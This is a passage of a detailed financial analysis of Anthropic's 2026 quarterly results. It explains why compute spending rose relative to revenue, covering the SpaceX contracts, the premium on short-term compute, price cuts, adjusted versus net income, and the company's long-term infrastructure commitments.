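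For one thing, price trends measure what customers pay. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. When that premium disappears, the price falls even if serving costs haven't changed. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* makes a similar point about earlier estimates and adds that competition stops lowering prices once they reach a competitive level, whereas technical progress can continue.

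The estimate also tracks the cheapest model from any company, while many of Anthropic's customers pay for its best models. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full version of the study, holds performance fixed, but customers tend to move up to better models as they appear. The average price of using Claude apparently hardly changed in the first quarter of 2026, even as the price of any fixed level of ability fell sharply.

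Cheaper serving improved Anthropic's compute ratio only because the company didn't have to pass all of the savings on to customers. Suppose the cost of serving a million tokens falls from $2.00 to $0.50. If the price stays at $10, the cost of serving falls from 20 cents per dollar of revenue to 5. If competition pushes the price down to $2.50, serving still costs 20 cents per dollar of revenue, and customers receive the whole benefit.

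### More tokens for each job

Each token has become cheaper, but a typical job uses many more of them. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents may call the model hundreds of times. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, by contrast, has fallen.

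The full set of agent sessions that SemiAnalysis collected from Claude and OpenAI's Codex contains about 8,300 sessions, with 3.4 million requests and 610 billion tokens, which together cost more than $3 million. An average session therefore made about 410 requests, processed more than 70 million tokens and cost over $360. Most of those tokens were repeated context, which is why caching matters so much. But even if the cost per token falls by three-quarters, a job that uses ten times as many tokens costs 2.5 times as much to serve.

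For customers who pay by the token, this raises Anthropic's revenue along with its compute costs. Longer jobs can still raise the compute cost per dollar of revenue, because they make each generated token more expensive. With ten replies in progress, the example chip produces a million tokens for $2.00 when the conversations are short and for $4.00 when they are long. If the price per token is the same for both, the cost of generating replies doubles from 20 cents per dollar of revenue to 40.

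## Why did the ratio rise to 58 cents in the third quarter?

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill grew by 77% and its revenue by 47%. Most of the additional compute appears to have come from SpaceX, which had charged a reduced fee in the second quarter while its capacity came online. Price cuts also held revenue down, but they account for only about 2 cents of the 10-cent rise in the ratio.

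### The reduced SpaceX fee in May and June

Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX is worth nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The full fee is $1.25 billion a month, but SpaceX charged less in May and June, while the new capacity was coming online, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison quotes. The reduced fee covered two of the second quarter's three months, so it may have helped lower that quarter's ratio to 48 cents.

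The reduction was at most $2.5 billion, the full fee for both months. Adding that to the second-quarter bill of about $5.56 billion would have raised the ratio to about 70 cents.

Anthropic did pay something. Neither company has disclosed the amount, but SpaceX's quarterly reports allow an estimate. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, which comes to about $1.5 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, later reported that Customer B is Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is right, Anthropic paid about $1.0 billion less than the full fee for the two months. At the full fee, the second-quarter ratio would have been about 57 cents.

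That is almost the third quarter's 58 cents, but the discount may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic was also getting fewer chips in May and June. When it announced the deal on 6 May, it described a data centre with just over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's final prospectus in June described about 325,000 chips across two sites. At $1.25 billion a month, that is about $3,850 per chip a month. Renting 220,000 chips at this price from 6 May to the end of June would have cost a little under $1.6 billion, close to what Customer B paid.

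Anthropic may therefore have paid roughly the normal price for the chips it had. The comparison is rough, because chips at the two sites may have different prices and SpaceX has not disclosed how many were running each week. Still, it gives little support to Zitron's suspicion that the low fee was mainly a favour.

The second quarter was a poor guide to the third. By June, Anthropic had agreed to pay for much more compute from July onwards, whether or not its revenue grew as fast. However, 57 cents overstates what the second-quarter ratio would have been at full capacity, because Anthropic was rationing subscribers' usage at the time and could probably have sold more with more chips.

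### Where the additional $4.3 billion went

Customer B accounted for about $5.03 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or 34.5% of the $14.575 billion total. The table uses that figure to divide Anthropic's compute bill, assuming that Customer B is Anthropic and that SpaceX's revenue from it equals Anthropic's expense.

| Compute expense ($ billion) | Second quarter | Third quarter | Increase |
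|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, up to the $1.25 billion monthly fee | 1.50 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| SpaceX, above that fee | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| All other compute | 4.06 | 4.83 | 0.77 |
| Total | 5.56 | 9.86 | 4.30 |

SpaceX accounts for about four-fifths of the increase. Anthropic already owed more than half of the total increase under the June terms, and another $1.28 billion came from capacity it added later. The October filing confirms that Anthropic signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October.

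Excluding the SpaceX chips, Anthropic's compute cost 19% more than in the second quarter, but revenue grew faster, so this cost fell from about 35 cents per dollar of revenue to 29. The overall ratio would not have been 29 cents without those chips, because Anthropic could not have both earned the same revenue and done the same research. But the split suggests that the new capacity caused the rise and that Anthropic's older contracts had not become more expensive relative to revenue.

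The two companies may spread the same payments differently over the life of a contract, so these amounts could be off by several hundred million dollars. Even then, SpaceX would still account for most of the increase.

### What Anthropic means by short-term compute

Anthropic attributes the rise to short-term compute commitments and doesn't mention SpaceX. The November amendment to its prospectus says that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under such commitments. That was 51% of the quarter's compute bill. According to the passage Dina quotes, this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts.

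According to the filing, the new compute "partially offset" improvements in underlying efficiency. That is correct compared with a year earlier, because the ratio had fallen from 148 cents to 58. But the new compute more than offset the improvements since the second quarter, as stated in the filing's next sentence.

Anthropic doesn't name the suppliers of its short-term compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the $5.0 billion almost exactly matches Customer B's payments to SpaceX, but doesn't treat them as the same money. The SpaceX contract runs until 2029, but it could still count as short-term because the June terms let either side give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Anthropic was firmly committed for only about six months. The match could be a coincidence, but SpaceX is the most likely source of most of this compute.

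According to Dina, TechCrunch instead linked the weaker margins to deals with smaller cloud providers such as Britain's Nscale. This explanation is less convincing for the third quarter because Cape Fear Advisors reports that Nscale has promised its "best efforts" to obtain financing for its Anthropic contract, which suggests that at least some of that capacity does not exist yet. Also, if SpaceX supplied $5.0 billion of short-term compute, that leaves almost nothing for Nscale to have supplied.

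### Why short-term compute costs more

A supplier that rents out chips for a short time risks having them sit idle afterwards. Suppose it needs an average of $1,000 a month per chip to cover its costs (the numbers are invented). It can charge a three-year customer $1,000 a month, but if it rents for six months at a time and expects two idle months between customers, it has to charge about $1,333. A long contract also makes it easier for the supplier to borrow money to buy the chips.

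During a shortage, a supplier runs less risk of idle time but can charge more because customers have few alternatives. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX told the SEC in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had kept the right to take its chips back, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the contract's short term. So if Anthropic did pay SpaceX a high price, scarcity explains it better than Anthropic wanting flexibility.

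Anthropic says it buys short-term compute when demand is high. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) describes this as a scheduling problem, since customers may be ready to use a model before the provider's cheaper capacity is available. The provider then has to pay more or turn work away.

Customer demand alone probably didn't require $5.0 billion of additional chips. Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 15 cents per dollar in the first half of the year. At that rate, serving all its customers in the third quarter would have taken about $2.5 billion of compute. Its other capacity cost $4.9 billion, so in principle it could have served everyone without buying short-term compute.

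Without the short-term chips, Anthropic would have had only about $2.4 billion left for research, compared with an average of about $3.25 billion a quarter in the first half. With them, it had about $7.4 billion. Even if the cost of serving had doubled to 30 cents per dollar of revenue, about $4.8 billion would have been left for research. Research compute therefore probably grew from the second quarter's level of about $3.9 billion, and may have almost doubled.

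Some of the expensive capacity therefore probably allowed Anthropic to serve more customers without cutting back its research. It also needed spare chips for other reasons, such as peak demand, so the calculation doesn't show how it used any particular data centre. The calculation does suggest that the shortage was partly due to how much research Anthropic wanted to do.

### How much the higher price explains

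At the second quarter's ratio of 48 cents, compute would have cost Anthropic about $8.15 billion on revenue of $16.956 billion. It actually cost about $1.7 billion more. The higher price of short-term compute would explain the whole difference if it was about 50% above the long-contract price, because the $5.0 billion of short-term compute Anthropic bought would then have cost about $3.3 billion under long contracts.

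But this calculation adjusts only the third quarter for expensive compute, and the second quarter probably included some too. If the $1.5 billion from SpaceX in the second quarter was also short-term compute at the same premium, both quarters need adjusting. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the premium, so the first column below is an assumption.

| Assumed premium for short-term compute | Second-quarter ratio without the premium | Third-quarter ratio without the premium | Remaining rise |
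|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 cents | 58.2 cents | 10.1 cents |
| 25% | 45.5 cents | 52.3 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 50% | 43.8 cents | 48.3 cents | 4.5 cents |
| 100% | 41.6 cents | 43.4 cents | 1.8 cents |

A premium of 50% would explain a little more than half of the rise. Short-term compute would have to cost about two and a half times as much as comparable long-term compute to explain all of it. "Significantly more" could mean a gap that large, but that seems unlikely. The quantity of compute probably also grew faster than revenue, and cheaper contracts alone would not have prevented that part of the rise.

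### Price cuts and slower growth

Anthropic also cut some of its prices, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to an estimate in the filing. Without the cuts, revenue would have been about $17.56 billion and the compute ratio about 56 cents. This assumes customers would have used Claude just as much at the old prices. If the lower prices led them to use it more, the net loss of revenue was smaller, but the extra use also took up chips.

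The price cuts reduced revenue by only about 3.4%. If usage and the compute bill had stayed the same, the cuts would have had to reduce revenue by about 17% to raise the ratio from 48 cents to 58.

The price cuts don't explain much of the slowdown in revenue growth. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, still far below the second quarter's 144%. To keep the ratio at 48 cents, revenue needed to grow by 77%, as fast as the compute bill, to about $20.5 billion. That is $3.5 billion more than Anthropic earned, and the price cuts account for about a sixth of the gap.

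Revenue growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, a rate that would more than quadruple revenue in a year. It would have lowered the ratio if compute had grown only as fast as it did in any quarter of 2025. The second quarter's growth was also hard to match because it followed a surge that Anthropic had not expected.

Enforcement of Anthropic's usage policy may also have contributed to the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who violated the policy, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If much of that revenue came in the second quarter and Anthropic then cut those customers off, losing them would explain some of the slower growth. The filing doesn't divide the amount by quarter, so this remains a guess.

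### A passing shortage or a lasting squeeze?

Anthropic describes the expensive compute as a stopgap while cheaper long-term capacity comes online. Dina reports that TechCrunch's Russell Brandom largely accepted this and said the fall in margins was more likely a blip than a lasting problem. The breakdown by supplier gives this view some support, because compute from suppliers other than SpaceX became cheaper relative to revenue.

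The increase is temporary but will last for several quarters. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December. That is two and a half times the monthly fee in the June prospectus, and the total over the life of the contracts could reach $120.5 billion. Anthropic must give 90 days' notice to leave either agreement, and it cannot give notice until January 2027 on one and March on the other. The earliest it could leave is early April for the first and the end of May for the second.

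Cape Fear Advisors assumes that SpaceX is the first supplier Anthropic would drop. This is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic having enough other chips by then. If demand from customers and researchers keeps growing, Anthropic may add the cheaper capacity and still keep the expensive capacity, which would lower the average price of its compute without reducing its total bill.

Lower prices for customers could have a longer effect than expensive contracts. Anthropic can let a contract end, but it would struggle to reverse a price cut while competitors are cutting prices. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, expects the average token price to keep falling and new chips to produce more tokens per unit of electricity. Lower prices raise the ratio only if they fall faster than the cost of serving and customers don't make up the difference by using more.

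In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion, but Anthropic reported an operating loss. The quarter included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, which is large enough to explain the miss on its own, so the miss doesn't show that the compute bill surprised outsiders.

The third-quarter rise seems to have come much more from scarce chips and fast-growing research than from falling prices. Anthropic appears to have been willing to pay a high price for compute it could have done without if it had slowed its research. Nothing in these figures suggests that Claude had become unprofitable to serve.

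### Early evidence on the fourth quarter

The fourth quarter ends on 31 December, so the main evidence so far comes from contracts. SpaceX received an average of about $1.68 billion a month from Customer B in the third quarter, and Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion in December. The fees for October and November are not public. Cape Fear Advisors also finds that $5.2 billion of longer-term commitments to other suppliers falls due in the fourth quarter.

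The table combines these amounts under three assumptions: the payments equal the quarter's expense, Anthropic buys no other short-term compute, and revenue rises by $5.4 billion, as it did in the third quarter.

| Monthly SpaceX fee in October and November | Total compute bill | Compute ratio | Revenue growth needed to stay at 58 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.68 billion, the third-quarter average | $11.7 billion | 52 cents | 18% |
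| $2.39 billion, halfway to the full fee | $13.1 billion | 58 cents | 33% |
| $3.1 billion, the full fee | $14.5 billion | 65 cents | 47% |

The halfway case would leave the ratio almost unchanged. Even if the fee stayed low in October and November and the ratio improved, the full SpaceX fee would apply to all three months of the following quarter. SpaceX would charge Anthropic $9.3 billion for that quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

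## Why did a lower ratio produce an operating profit?

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 because compute and all its other costs grew much more slowly than revenue. The lower compute ratio contributed a little more than half of the improvement. Anthropic would have made a loss without it, but the lower ratio would not have been enough by itself to produce a profit.

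### From a 35% loss to an 8% profit

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). It made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost $1.667 billion in the first.

Adding that loss to first-quarter revenue of $4.731 billion gives total operating expenses of $6.398 billion. Compute was about $3.39 billion of this, leaving $3.01 billion for everything else. In the second quarter, compute was about $5.56 billion of the $10.581 billion in total operating expenses, leaving $5.03 billion for everything else.

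| | First quarter | Cents per dollar | Second quarter | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | 100.0 | $11.56 billion | 100.0 |
| Compute | $3.39 billion | 71.6 | $5.56 billion | 48.1 |
| All other costs | $3.01 billion | 63.6 | $5.03 billion | 43.5 |
| Operating result | −$1.67 billion | −35.2 | $0.97 billion | 8.4 |

The operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) rose by about 44 percentage points. Compute costs fell by about 24 points as a share of revenue, and other costs fell by about 20.

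Revenue grew by 144%, while compute expense grew by 64% and other costs by 67%, so both costs fell relative to sales. Compute contributed more to the profit only because it was the larger cost, since its growth was not held down much more tightly than that of the rest of the budget.

If the compute ratio had stayed at the first quarter's 71.6 cents per dollar of revenue, compute would have cost about $8.28 billion in the second quarter, or $2.72 billion more than it did. The $974 million profit would then have been a loss of about $1.75 billion. The table repeats this calculation for other costs.

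| Second quarter 2026 | Compute, cents per dollar | Other costs, cents per dollar | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 48 | 43 | $0.97 billion |
| Compute ratio unchanged from first quarter | 72 | 43 | −$1.75 billion |
| Other costs unchanged as a share of revenue | 48 | 64 | −$1.35 billion |
| Neither changed | 72 | 64 | −$4.07 billion |

Other costs also determine how high the compute ratio can go before the company makes a loss. In the first quarter, Anthropic would have needed a ratio below about 36 cents to make an operating profit. By the second quarter, the limit had risen to about 57 cents. The 56-cent ratio Anthropic forecast in May would therefore have produced a large loss in the first quarter but a very small profit in the second.

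### Pay, sales and administration

The other costs are salaries, stock-based pay, sales and marketing, administration, and smaller items such as customer support. They came to about $8.0 billion in the first half of 2026. Roughly $3.2 billion of that was researchers' pay and other research costs, and most of the rest was sales and administration.

Stock-based pay counts as an operating expense even though it uses no cash. Anthropic's adjusted operating income excludes this pay and non-cash charitable contributions, so the difference between adjusted and ordinary operating income is the total of these two items.

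In the second quarter, adjusted operating income was about $2.2 billion, a 19% margin, so the two items came to about $1.2 billion. Tully gives adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the half-year, which implies an adjusted loss of about $0.6 billion in the first quarter. The two items therefore came to about $1.1 billion that quarter. The table shows each cost in cents per dollar of revenue. The first-quarter split could be off by a cent or so because Anthropic rounds its margins.

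| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 72 | 48 | 58 |
| Stock-based pay and non-cash donations | about 23 | about 11 | 18 |
| Remaining costs | about 40 | about 33 | 27 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

Stock-based pay and donations accounted for about 12 of the 20 points that other costs contributed to the margin improvement, because they hardly grew in dollars while revenue more than doubled. The remaining costs contributed about 8 points. They doubled, from about $1.9 billion to $3.8 billion, but still grew more slowly than revenue.

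Some of those remaining costs, such as cloud marketplace fees, rise with sales. EconoTimes puts cloud sales at 48% of first-half revenue. Assuming the marketplaces keep 20% of those sales, their fees come to nearly 10 cents per dollar of revenue in both quarters. Salaries, offices and the rest would then have fallen from about 31 cents per dollar of revenue to 23. One would expect these costs to grow more slowly than sales, because Anthropic can sell 144% more tokens without increasing its staff by as much.

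The adjusted margin improved by about 31 points, and the lower compute ratio accounts for about 24 of them, or about three-quarters. It accounts for a little over half of the improvement in the ordinary margin.

### Comparing the $559 million forecast with the result

The $559 million operating profit that Anthropic forecast in May excluded stock-based pay, as Analytics Drift also reported. It is therefore more comparable to the adjusted operating income of about $2.2 billion, almost four times the forecast, than to the $974 million.

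| Second quarter 2026 | Forecast | Result | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| Compute | $6.1 billion | $5.6 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| Other costs, without stock-based pay and donations | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $0.6 billion | $2.2 billion | +$1.6 billion |

The forecast and the adjusted figure may not be exactly comparable. The May reports mentioned only stock-based pay as an exclusion, so the forecast may have counted charitable contributions as a cost, whereas the adjusted figure doesn't. If so, the comparable result is $2.2 billion minus whatever Anthropic recorded for donations that quarter. It can't be lower than $974 million, the profit after all operating costs. Anthropic therefore beat its forecast whether or not the forecast counted donations. It probably did so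 by a lot, because the comparable result also excludes stock-based pay, which was about $1.1 billion in the following quarter and is unlikely to have been tiny in this one.

The reduced SpaceX fee matters more to the strict operating profit than to the adjusted one. Anthropic seems to have paid about $1.0 billion less than the full fee for May and June. Paying the full fee would have reduced the strict profit to almost zero, but would still have left about $1.2 billion of adjusted profit, twice the forecast. This is a harsh test, because Anthropic was also getting fewer chips in those months. It suggests that Zitron was right to think the first operating profit fragile, but not that the May forecast depended on the discount.

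### Adjusted profit includes the cost of training

Training is the most obvious expense for an AI developer to leave out of a flattering profit figure. Anthropic's adjusted operating income doesn't leave it out, and the third-quarter numbers are detailed enough to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives both adjustments for that quarter ("GAAP" refers to standard US accounting rules):

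| Third quarter 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$0.57 billion |
| Stock-based pay added back | $1.07 billion |
| Non-cash charitable contributions added back | $1.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.46 billion |

That is 14.5% of revenue, which rounds to the 15% margin Anthropic reports. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, also puts the adjusted figure at $2.5 billion. A third adjustment worth billions would not fit these figures. If Anthropic had also added back its research compute, the margin would have been above 40%, even on a cautious estimate of research's share of compute.

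According to a PitchBook analyst cited by EconoTimes, the figure should include training costs because models less than six months old brought in 80% of third-quarter revenue.

### Back to an operating loss in the third quarter

Anthropic's operating result fell by $1.54 billion in the third quarter, to a loss of $567 million. Deutscher gives the loss as $536 million, but this must be a mistake, because Sacra puts the operating loss for the first nine months at $1.260 billion, and subtracting the first half's loss of $693 million leaves $567 million.

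The operating margin fell by about 12 points. Compute lowered it by 10 points, and stock-based pay and donations lowered it by another 7. The remaining costs grew by about 22%, less than half as fast as revenue, which raised the margin by between 5 and 6 points.

Nolan writes that Anthropic blames the loss primarily on compute it bought under short-term commitments, but the donation charge was at least as important. At the second quarter's compute ratio, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. Removing only the donation charge would have produced a profit of about $1.4 billion. Sacra instead reports the short-term compute commitments as the company's explanation for the decline in the adjusted margin. They explain that decline well, since the adjusted margin excludes donations and fell only because compute took a larger share of revenue.

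The short-term compute cost $5 billion in total. Deutscher also calls this a "$5 billion charge", but it was not a one-off penalty on top of the normal bill.

The $1.96 billion for donations came from a programme in which Anthropic matches its employees' gifts to charity. It involved no cash, presumably because the company gives or promises its own shares. The charge can vary widely from quarter to quarter, depending on when employees pledge and what the shares are worth. It is unrelated to the cost of running Claude, so there is a good case for excluding it when judging the compute ratio. It is still a cost to the other shareholders, whose stake in the company shrinks.

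Adjusted operating income rose by about $0.3 billion because revenue grew, even though the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Some October articles put the margin at 11%, including *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which took the number from Bloomberg. The amendment of 2 November replaced that figure with 15%.

### Why the net loss was $23.3 billion

Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so do the notes, and a company that carries its notes at current value must record the increase as a loss.

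Suppose a start-up borrows $100 with a note that converts into ten shares, each worth $10. A year later, new investors pay $25 a share. The note is now worth $250, so the start-up records a $150 loss, even though it hasn't paid any cash and its sales may have been excellent. If the lender converts, the start-up issues ten shares and no longer owes the debt. If the share price had fallen instead, the start-up would have recorded a gain.

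Anthropic's revaluation losses were very large because its valuation rose so fast. According to Sacra, it rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. The table separates the revaluation from the operating loss, and the third row shows the rest of the net loss.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and other financing instruments | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
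| Other items, such as interest and taxes | about $7.7 billion | about $0.8 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

*Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters story, attributes the first-half loss largely to the convertible notes. *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says* (Dina, 2026) adds that the charge is not a cash cost of running the business. Both are right, but the revaluation doesn't explain the whole loss. The other items in the first half were about eleven times as large as the operating loss, so adding back the revaluation would not give the operating result.

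The quarterly results show that the net loss had little to do with compute. *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026) reports a net loss of $66.3 billion for Anthropic in the second quarter, which leaves about $14.4 billion for the first. The second quarter thus had by far the largest net loss, even though it had the lowest compute ratio and the only operating profit. In the third quarter, the net loss shrank by 65% while the operating result got worse.

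Mowshowitz dismisses the $80 billion as the result of "the stock going up" and says the notes had effectively been converted already. This is mostly fair. The notes do transfer value to their holders, who get shares now worth far more than they paid, while everyone else's stake shrinks. But that transfer depends on the terms of past funding rounds. Nothing Anthropic could do about chip or token prices would have changed it much, unless it made the company less valuable. The charges end once the notes become ordinary shares.

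### Why operating cash flow was positive

Operating cash flow is the cash a company receives from running its business minus the cash it spends doing so. Anthropic's was $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, and $6.6 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra. That leaves about $2.7 billion for the third quarter, when the company had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion.

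The revaluation of the notes, stock-based pay and the donation charge were all non-cash items. Adding the last two back to the operating loss gives $2.46 billion, close to the cash that came in.

In the first half, the same adjustment gives only $1.62 billion, about $2.3 billion less than the cash flow. Much of the difference probably came from timing. A customer who pays $120 in June for a year of Claude adds $120 to June's cash flow but only $10 to June's revenue. With such prepayments, a fast-growing company can take in more cash than it earns. Anthropic may also have used some compute before paying for it, which has the same effect until it pays.

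Interest also adds to Anthropic's operating cash flow. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which would earn nearly $1 billion a quarter at an assumed 3% a year. American accounting rules normally include interest received in operating cash flow but, for a company like this, exclude it from operating income. A large part of the third quarter's cash flow may therefore have been interest on money from investors.

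Anthropic had an operating loss in the first half, though Mowshowitz calls it profitable, citing its operating cash flow of $3.9 billion. That cash flow is evidence that the company wasn't using up its funds, as it had in the first nine months of 2025, when operations used about $2 billion. Operating cash flow excludes purchases of long-lived equipment, however. Tully reports that these came to only $482 million in the first half because Anthropic rented most of its chips. If it buys more of them, it will spend cash without lowering operating cash flow.

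### Which figure to use

| Question | Measure | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of each dollar of sales goes to compute? | Compute ratio | 55 cents | 58 cents |
| Do sales cover all the costs of the business? | Operating income | −$0.69 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Would they, without stock-based pay and non-cash donations? | Adjusted operating income | $1.62 billion | $2.46 billion |
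| What was the result for shareholders after financing and taxes? | Net income | −$80.7 billion | −$23.3 billion |
| Did the business bring in more cash than it used? | Operating cash flow | $3.93 billion | about $2.7 billion |

Adjusted operating income is the best of these for following the effect of the compute ratio from quarter to quarter, because a single large donation charge doesn't distort it. But it overstates Anthropic's profitability because it excludes the cost of paying employees in shares. Employees accept those shares in place of cash, and a company that stopped granting them would have to raise salaries or lose staff.

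A stricter compromise leaves out only the donations. Anthropic then made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8% of revenue. Its second-quarter margin was at least 8%, and higher if that quarter also included donations. On this measure, Anthropic was modestly profitable in both quarters, with margins well below the adjusted figures of 19% and 15%.

Stock-based pay is also likely to grow. EconoTimes reports that at the end of September, Anthropic still had $32.3 billion of expense to record for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive over time. Spread evenly over four years, a common period for such awards, that would be about $2 billion a quarter, nearly twice the third quarter's total stock-based pay. Private companies often also make some of these awards conditional on a stock-market listing. If Anthropic did, its November listing could bring a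 large part of the expense into the fourth quarter, and operating income could fall sharply even if the compute ratio improves.

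## Can the ratio stay this low?

A return to 48 cents looks unlikely in the next year, and revenue would have to grow about 24% every quarter for the ratio to stay at 58. Anthropic has signed contracts that would more than triple its annual computing bill, while most of its customers have committed to very little spending.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The first November amendment lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of that to come due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and almost all of the rest by 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a second amendment on 10 November raised these figures to $900.9 billion, $451.6 billion and $70.7 billion. The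 increases are only about 1%, so the calculations below use the first set.

Dina reports that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. The main known exception is the SpaceX agreements, which have 90-day notice periods. Some of the other contracts are also "take-or-pay", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which means that Anthropic pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. If a company reserves 100 chips at $10 each on these terms and needs only 60, it still pays $1,000, or almost $17 for each chip it uses.

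Some of the obligations last much longer than the chips will. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that some power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as Anthropic's chip leases. One example, from Cape Fear Advisors, is a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf. A site like that needs about four successive sets of chips, and Anthropic has presumably contracted for at most the first. The amounts listed for the 2030s are therefore probably well below what it will cost to use those sites.

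### Why earlier totals were smaller

Between September and November, news reports gave at least five different totals for Anthropic's commitments. The totals differ mostly because they cover different dates and different sets of contracts.

| Total | Source document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | September draft | Commitments over about a decade |
| More than $600 billion | October draft | Future infrastructure costs Anthropic already faced |
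| $750 billion | October draft | The same, plus about $150 billion still under negotiation |
| $542–567 billion | Filing of 26 October | $417 billion starting in 2026–27 and $125–150 billion starting in 2028–31 |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones and leases not yet started |

The first three rows come from reports that Dina summarises, and the fourth from Forlini. Her total seems to omit many cloud contracts, which Kahn and a colleague put at $475 billion or more. Adding $475 billion to her $417 billion gives $892 billion, very close to the November figure. The match may be a coincidence, but the omission would explain why two articles about the same filing, published on the same day, give such different totals.

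Anthropic was also still signing deals. Rijo reports that the company's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the filing and the first amendment.

### The revenue needed

If the $69.8 billion were Anthropic's whole compute bill for the 12 months to September 2027, the revenue needed for any given ratio would be:

revenue needed = $69.8 billion ÷ target ratio

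A ratio of 48 cents requires about $145 billion in annual revenue, 56 cents about $125 billion, and 58 cents about $120 billion. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow from its third-quarter level.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | 103 cents |
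| 10% | $87 billion | 81 cents |
| 15% | $97 billion | 72 cents |
| 24% | $120 billion | 58 cents |
| 26% | $125 billion | 56 cents |
| 33% | $145 billion | 48 cents |
| 47%, as in the third quarter | $195 billion | 36 cents |

The latest run-rate figures are close to the 58-cent path. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and grew by up to 25% in the next three months, to about $81 billion on 31 October.

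Most of the recent increase in Anthropic's run rate came in October. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, so it rose by only about 9% in August and September together and then by 14% in October. Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the latest 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one busy month can move the figure a lot. Anthropic warns in the filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

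Even $81 billion would be far too little if it stopped there. Over a full year, it would give a ratio of 86 cents.

### Commitments are not the same as expense

The $69.8 billion is what Anthropic's contracts require it to pay, and its actual compute expense could be higher or lower. If a data centre opens late, some of the expense moves into a later year. Anthropic may also pay for some capacity before using it, so the expense would come after the payment. The expense could be higher because the figure omits anything Anthropic has yet to order. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and could do so again.

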